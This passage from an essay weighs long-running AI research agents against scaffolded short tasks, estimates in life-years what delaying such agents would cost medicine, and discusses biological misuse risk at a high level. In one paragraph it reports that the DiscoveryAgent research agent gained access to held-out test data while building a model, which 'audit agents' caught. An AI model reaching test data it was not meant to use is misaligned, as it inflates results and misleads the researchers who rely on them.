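Two of the results above depended more on doing many tasks in parallel than on long runs. If Anthropic's agents divided their starting pool of more than 200,000 enzymes evenly, each had about 210 to examine. A scaffold can assign these shares to many models at once, as it can when scanning thousands of source files for security flaws. Kosmos does something similar with its 200 shorter runs, though it also has to choose each round of tasks based on the previous one.

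The protein campaign allows a rough comparison between the effects of training and of how people organise the work. In 48-hour sessions covering many targets at once, 22.6% of the designs from Claude Opus 4.8 bound, and 26.7% of those from Mythos Preview. Each model made 30 designs for each of 13 targets, so the difference is about 16 binders out of 390 designs and could be due to chance. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time in 24-hour sessions, its rate rose to 35.1%. Splitting the job into shorter, narrower sessions helped at least as much as changing the model. However, the narrower sessions also had up to three times as much computing power in total and covered two extra targets, so the gain may not come entirely from working on one target at a time.

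*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. It describes a research agent that can work alone or pause between rounds for a scientist to choose the next hypothesis. The researchers first had the agent work alone on an astronomy problem, writing a program to sort variable stars into seven types. They gave other systems the same problem and scored the resulting programs on stars that none of the systems should have seen. The score is balanced accuracy, the average success rate over the seven types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

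| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2, a research agent | 63.43% |
| Coding agent, one prompt | 80.91% |
| AutoDiscovery, a research agent | 83.09% |
| Program using features chosen by experts | 83.56% |
| Coding agent that a loop keeps working | 84.05% |
| Kosmos | 85.12% |
| DiscoveryAgent, working alone | 86.23% |

A simple loop that kept the coding agent working towards the same goal added about three percentage points, enough to beat the experts' program. DiscoveryAgent's more elaborate scaffold scored about two points higher than the loop, though DiscoveryAgent's lead over Kosmos could be chance. Working longer therefore helped, and ordinary software around the model kept it working. But the coding agents had presumably been trained on long programming tasks, and a model without that training might make no progress in the same loop. AI-Scientist-v2 also ran a long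 automatic process, but its result was poor.

Queen and colleagues then tried a biological problem, predicting how mutations change a protein's function. The version steered by a scientist did better than the same system working alone, and was beaten by only one of 106 published methods. The researchers caution that the budgets in their comparisons were unequal, so the exact margins deserve little weight. But the result fits the finding by Kosmos's evaluators that agents are fairly reliable at carrying out an analysis and weaker at interpreting the results. The scientist steps in at the interpretation stage.

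This supports the view that human direction can replace some autonomy, but it doesn't show that models trained only on short tasks would be enough. DiscoveryAgent still plans and runs a whole investigation of one hypothesis between the scientist's decisions.

Agents' mistakes are another reason to keep a person involved. Queen and colleagues cite analyses in which AI scientists used evidence selectively, drew conclusions that their experiments didn't support, and failed to change course after contrary results. DiscoveryAgent also gained access to test data while building a model. The researchers discovered this by using "audit agents", which search the complete record of a project for errors. They then went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and repeated the work. Scientists who worked with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work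 by hand. So agents may also be useful for checking agents, although a scaffold could probably divide much of that checking into short tasks.

Some errors can be prevented without a longer run or a better-trained model. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that retrieves coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, which can invalidate everything that follows. A simple program that always fetches the right version would prevent this. Many routine jobs are also short. In the August report that covers the protein designs, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 took 23 minutes to turn a laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical into a finished analysis that matched the laboratory's own.

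### Why mathematics is different

The strongest case for long autonomous work is in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

A more famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One of its techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so he devised a replacement, a chain of transformations,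 and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied. So a person chose the direction here too, but Claude contributed far more than routine analysis.

Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. The next day, two organisations responsible for Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran it through several independent checking programs. Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is short enough to compare with the accepted version. Zvi's *AI #196* notes that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000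 lines.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can rely on the proof anyway, but a biologist given 17 million lines of argument about why neurons die would still have to test it in the laboratory.

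The difference can be put as a cost. Suppose an agent produces a candidate result for g dollars, checking it costs c, and a share s of the candidates are right. Then

cost of each confirmed result = (g + c) / s

Suppose an agent produces candidate results for $10 each, and one in 1,000 is right. If a computer can check each one for $1, a confirmed result costs $11,000, and the agent can keep trying until it finds one. If each check is a $5,000 experiment, a confirmed result costs about $5 million. To bring that down to $11,000, almost half of the agent's candidates would have to be right before testing. In biology an agent can't rely on trying everything, so it needs good judgement about which ideas to test. The evaluations of Kosmos found that it was weakest at this.

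Slow experiments also make it hard to train agents directly on biology, whereas Lean can score a proof within minutes or hours. Developers can train agents on mathematics and programming and hope the skill carries over. Some of it evidently has, since Claude managed the protein campaign. Developers can also try to make experiments faster. Anthropic has put the people who train Claude in biology and the people who run its laboratory on one team, which might eventually let the company train on real experimental results.

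Designing binders is the part of biology most like mathematics. It is fairly clear whether a design binds its target, and a laboratory can test more than a thousand designs in a few weeks, though finding out whether a binder helps a patient takes far longer. The agents' best confirmed results in biology are also in binder design.

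## What a delay in research agents would cost in medicine

A protein that binds its target or a hypothesis about ageing neurons is years away from helping a patient, and most such ideas fail before then. The loss from a delay in research agents therefore depends on how much of that time they can save and how many failures they can prevent.

### From idea to patient

Drug development usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials mainly check safety in people, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it in larger groups and compare it with other treatments. Finally, a regulator decides whether to approve the drug.

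| Stage | Share that succeed | What a research agent can shorten today |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 80% | Reading, data analysis and design, but not laboratory tests |
| Turning it into a promising lead | 75% | The same |
| Improving the lead | 85% | Choosing which versions to make and test |
| Safety tests before human trials | 69% | Mostly analysis of results |
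| Phase I | 47.3% | Mostly analysis and paperwork |
| Phase II | 28.0% | Mostly analysis and paperwork |
| Phase III | 55.0% | Mostly analysis and paperwork |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | Preparing the application |

The first four rates are older industry figures used in *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*. The last four come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) and cover 10,954 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023. Multiplying the first four gives a 35% chance of reaching human trials, and multiplying the last four gives a 6.7% chance of approval after that. Roughly one project in 42 would be approved.

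The last column is a rough judgement based on what current agents do. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed systems including Robin, Kosmos and Google's co-scientist, and found that they work on papers, data and simulations while people carry out the experiments. Laboratory robots exist, but they mostly follow fixed procedures and don't rethink a hypothesis when an experiment fails.

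Sources differ on how long all this takes. According to figures in *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design*, a new drug takes about 2.6 years from first synthesis to first human test, and another 6.7 years to reach an application for approval. Those figures exclude the search for a molecule and the regulator's review. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, puts the average time from Phase I to approval at 10.5 years. Both sources are consistent with the usual estimate of 10 to 15 years in total.

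The estimated chance of success also depends on how researchers count. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) found that 13.8% of programmes entering Phase I led to approval. They followed each drug through its trials and assumed it had passed any earlier phase for which records were missing. When they instead multiplied the success rates for separate phases, the same data gave 6.9%, almost the same as Chancellor's figure. Success rates vary even more between diseases. By the first method, 3.4% of cancer programmes succeeded, compared with 33.4% of programmes for vaccines against infectious diseases.

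### Making discovery ten times faster

If discovery takes D years out of a total of T, and agents make it k times faster, the new total is

new total = D/k + (T − D)

If a treatment takes 12 years to reach patients, 4 of them spent on discovery, and agents make discovery ten times faster, the total falls to 0.4 + 8, or 8.4 years. Patients get the treatment 3.6 years sooner. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years of testing and review.

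A tenfold speed-up of all 4 years of discovery is optimistic, because much of the work is done in the laboratory. If growing cells and testing molecules takes 2 of those years, and agents speed up only the other 2 tenfold, the total falls from 12 years to 10.2, a saving of 1.8 years. Cutting the 8 years of testing and review by a quarter would save 2 years, and regulators and companies could attempt that without research agents.

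Faster discovery also doesn't necessarily lead to more medicines. Trials need patients, doctors and money. If companies can afford to start trials of 100 drugs a year and agents propose 1,000 good molecules, 900 will have to wait. The treatments that succeed will arrive earlier, but the number approved each year will rise only if a larger share of the 100 succeeds.

### If agents also picked better targets

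Most drugs that reach Phase II fail there, often because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought. If agents chose targets well enough to raise Phase II success from 28% to 42%, about 10 of every 100 drugs entering trials would win approval, instead of 6.7.

The table shows how many medicines would result if companies started trials of 100 drugs a year. It includes only medicines whose discovery begins after today.

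| | Approved within 20 years | Approved within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| No agents (12 years, 6.7% succeed) | 54 | 188 |
| Faster discovery (8.4 years, 6.7%) | 78 | 212 |
| Better targets (12 years, 10%) | 80 | 280 |
| Both (8.4 years, 10%) | 116 | 316 |

Faster discovery adds 24 medicines within 20 years and the same 24 within 40, because it brings the flow of new medicines forward only once. Better targets add 26 within 20 years and 92 within 40, because they increase the number of new medicines each year. So over the long run, the medical case for agents depends more on their judgement in choosing targets than on their speed. Somebody would also have to pay for about 20 Phase III trials a year instead of 13.

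Nobody has yet shown that agents choose better targets, and the closest evidence is about choosing better patients. Wong and colleagues found an overall success rate of 10.3% when trials used a biomarker, such as a mutation in a tumour, to select patients, and 5.5% when they didn't. The gap is more impressive because most of the biomarker trials were in cancer, where drugs fail more often than average. But companies may also have used biomarkers mostly for diseases they already understood well. The comparison suggests that better knowledge of a disease can nearly double the success rate, though it doesn't show that agents can supply that knowledge.

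There is a little evidence about AI itself, though it comes from drug candidates whose development didn't need a research agent. AI-developed candidates had a higher success rate in the Goldman Sachs analysis mentioned earlier, but this could be chance because the analysis covered only about 100 of them. AI chose the target for rentosertib, which did well in one small trial.

Past scientific advances haven't raised drugs' overall success rates. Estimates of a drug's chance of approval have fallen from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7%. Chancellor suggests that companies may have used up the easier targets, and that a new drug has to compete with more existing ones. Part of the fall may be good, because companies now abandon weak drugs earlier and avoid paying for larger trials. Phase I success has fallen from above 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%.

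*Timelines of translational science* gives more reason to hope that agents could help. It also finds no improvement in the efficiency of clinical development, but it points to evidence that part of the problem lies in the earlier research that finds and confirms drug targets, where research agents do much of their work.

It is less certain that agents would choose drug targets well. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that language models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments. They also asked 12 leading models for hypotheses in two scientific fields and found that the answers converged. If every company's agent favours the same fashionable targets, a mistake about one of them will cause many drugs to fail at once. In a 2016 chemistry study they cite, a model trained on unpublished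 failures chose experiments better than experienced chemists did. Drug companies' records of failed projects might therefore improve target selection as much as longer training would.

### A formula for the cost of delay

In simplified form,

cost of delay = T × H × s

where T is the length of the delay in years, H is the yearly health gain once the extra treatments are in use, and s is the share of that gain that only the agents could deliver. H × s is the same quantity as A − S in the earlier formula for forgone benefit.

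H is commonly measured in life-years, where one life-year is one extra year of life for one person. Suppose the extra treatments would give 100,000 people a year 10 more years of life each. H is then 1,000,000 life-years, and a two-year delay would mean losing 200,000 life-years if s is 0.1, or 1,800,000 if s is 0.9.

The formula still works if the treatments come into use gradually. If yearly benefits climb for a decade and then level off at H, starting that climb two years later reduces the total benefit by exactly 2 × H. If benefits keep growing because each discovery leads to others, the loss is larger.

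Governments or companies would choose T, although a pause might last longer than planned. H is a guess, but researchers can start from the number of people each disease kills. The share s is the hardest to estimate because it requires comparing a future with research agents to one in which scientists use predictors, short-task models and whatever else they develop in the meantime.

Agents' results so far support both high and low values for the share. Claude's protein designs and enzyme system suggest a low share, because specialists could have made the designs with existing tools and already knew about the enzyme system. The share could be high for problems that no specialist is studying. Bisht and colleagues also cite a study of AI research systems in which the underlying model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the scaffold explained 1.5%. If long-horizon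 training improves that reasoning, a weaker model with a good scaffold may be a poor substitute for a model trained this way.

The share s would probably also fall during the delay, as money and researchers moved to the remaining tools and those tools improved. A two-year delay would leave little time for this, while a ban with no end date would leave decades but also make T much larger.

### Postponed treatments and permanent losses

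Agents would still deliver most of their benefits after a temporary delay. With the numbers above and s at 0.9, they would add 45 million life-years over the first 50 years of full benefits. A two-year delay would remove 1.8 million of these, or 4%, but would not affect someone who falls ill twenty years after the treatment appears.

People who die during the delay lose everything the treatment would have given them. At 10 life-years each, the 1.8 million life-years correspond to 180,000 people, or 20,000 if s is 0.1. These deaths would come long after the decision to delay. If agents became available in January 2029 instead of January 2027, and treatments took 8.4 years to reach patients, the first delayed treatments would otherwise have arrived in the middle of 2035. A government could therefore end a two-year pause on time and see no medical harm for another six years.

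### What economists and sceptics estimate

Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold acceleration of biology. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that shows what this would require. It treats research as many different tasks, each of which can hold back the others. In his main example, where the tasks depend heavily on one another and wages make up two-thirds of research spending, the limit on acceleration is

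maximum speed-up = 1 / (⅔ × h)²

Here h is the share of today's human research tasks that people would still do, and AI is infinitely good at everything else.

| Share of human tasks that people still do | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 10% | 225 times |

The top row applies only if every machine and material used in research becomes infinitely productive. If AI can improve only half of them, because microscopes and buildings stay as they are, the maximum speed-up falls to 1.44 times. However capable AI is, it would have to take over more than half of human researchers' work to achieve a tenfold speed-up.

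The limit involves a square because automation both leaves fewer tasks to hold up the work and frees the whole budget for those that remain. In medicine, the second effect is probably weaker than in the model, because more money can pay for a larger trial but can't shorten a two-year follow-up. Jones thinks fields that depend heavily on experiments, such as drug development, may speed up only modestly even with superintelligence. He adds that an acceleration of 1.2 or 1.5 times would still matter enormously over the long run. Going from 12 years to 8.4 is an acceleration of about 1.4 times.

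Jones's model doesn't separate agents from other AI, but it gives a smaller H in the delay formula than Amodei expects, because trials and laboratory work still limit progress. It also suggests a larger s, because taking over many tasks matters more than excelling at one. Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure but did little by itself to speed up drug design. A research agent that can read, analyse, design and plan covers more of the work than any single predictor.

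Other critics doubt that faster research means faster progress. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compares today's forecasts with the productivity paradox, in which a new technology spreads widely without the expected rise in productivity. *Could AI slow science?* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers has grown exponentially, they write, while most available measures suggest that progress has slowed. AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to produce. They developed the argument in *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the offices of two American senators.

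They also worry that accurate predictions will replace understanding. In drug discovery, a model can predict a molecule's properties without explaining why the molecule has them. Astronomers once predicted the planets' movements well using a model that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and scientists satisfied with good predictions might likewise stop looking for a better theory.

The best data on the subject come from Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, which Bisht and colleagues summarise. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. Kapoor and Narayanan cite what seems to be an earlier version of the study, which found that AI users published only 67% more papers, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the method. Ambitious scientists may also be more likely to adopt AI, which would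 explain part of the difference.

Kapoor and Narayanan are persuasive about papers, but medicine also has clinical trials, a check that most sciences lack. A large, well-run trial can show that a drug helps patients even if nobody knows why, and a misleading paper can't change the result. Their argument applies better to choosing drug targets. An agent that links a gene to a disease, without understanding whether the gene causes it, may lead companies to take a drug that can't work into Phase II. The flood of weak papers would then lead to failed trials, and H would be smaller than an estimate based on the number of discoveries.

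### The chance of a biological weapon

An agent that helps a scientist design a treatment might also help somebody make a weapon. An engineered epidemic that killed 10 million people, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 10 years, would destroy 100 million life-years. If a two-year delay meant losing 200,000 life-years, it would have to reduce the chance of such an epidemic by 0.2 percentage points to save as many on average. If it meant losing 1,800,000, the reduction would have to be 1.8 points. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. The delay may also only postpone the danger, as it postpones most of the cures, unless governments use the time to improve vaccines and other defences.

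Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment on misuse so far, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together represented making a virus, using a harmless one. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

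Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models often made mistakes on the more technical design work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit therefore fits the data better than none, and a very large one is unlikely for novices using those models.

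Those models are now old. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. By the following spring, the best models could complete software tasks at least seven times as long, by METR's measure. Laboratory skill may have improved much less, but nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because better tools or more practised users could get more out of the same models.

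The trial also tested chatbots advising beginners, and many such chatbots would remain available if developers withheld agents. Its results are therefore better evidence of the harm chatbots could do than of the extra harm from agents, which is what matters when deciding whether to withhold agents. A trained biologist with a research agent might gain much more than a novice with a chatbot, or might gain little because the laboratory work is still the difficult part.

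Both a drug developer and an attacker depend on that laboratory work, but an attacker doesn't need eight years of clinical trials and regulatory review. If agents cut the same amount of time from the design stage for both, the attacker's total time would fall by a larger proportion.
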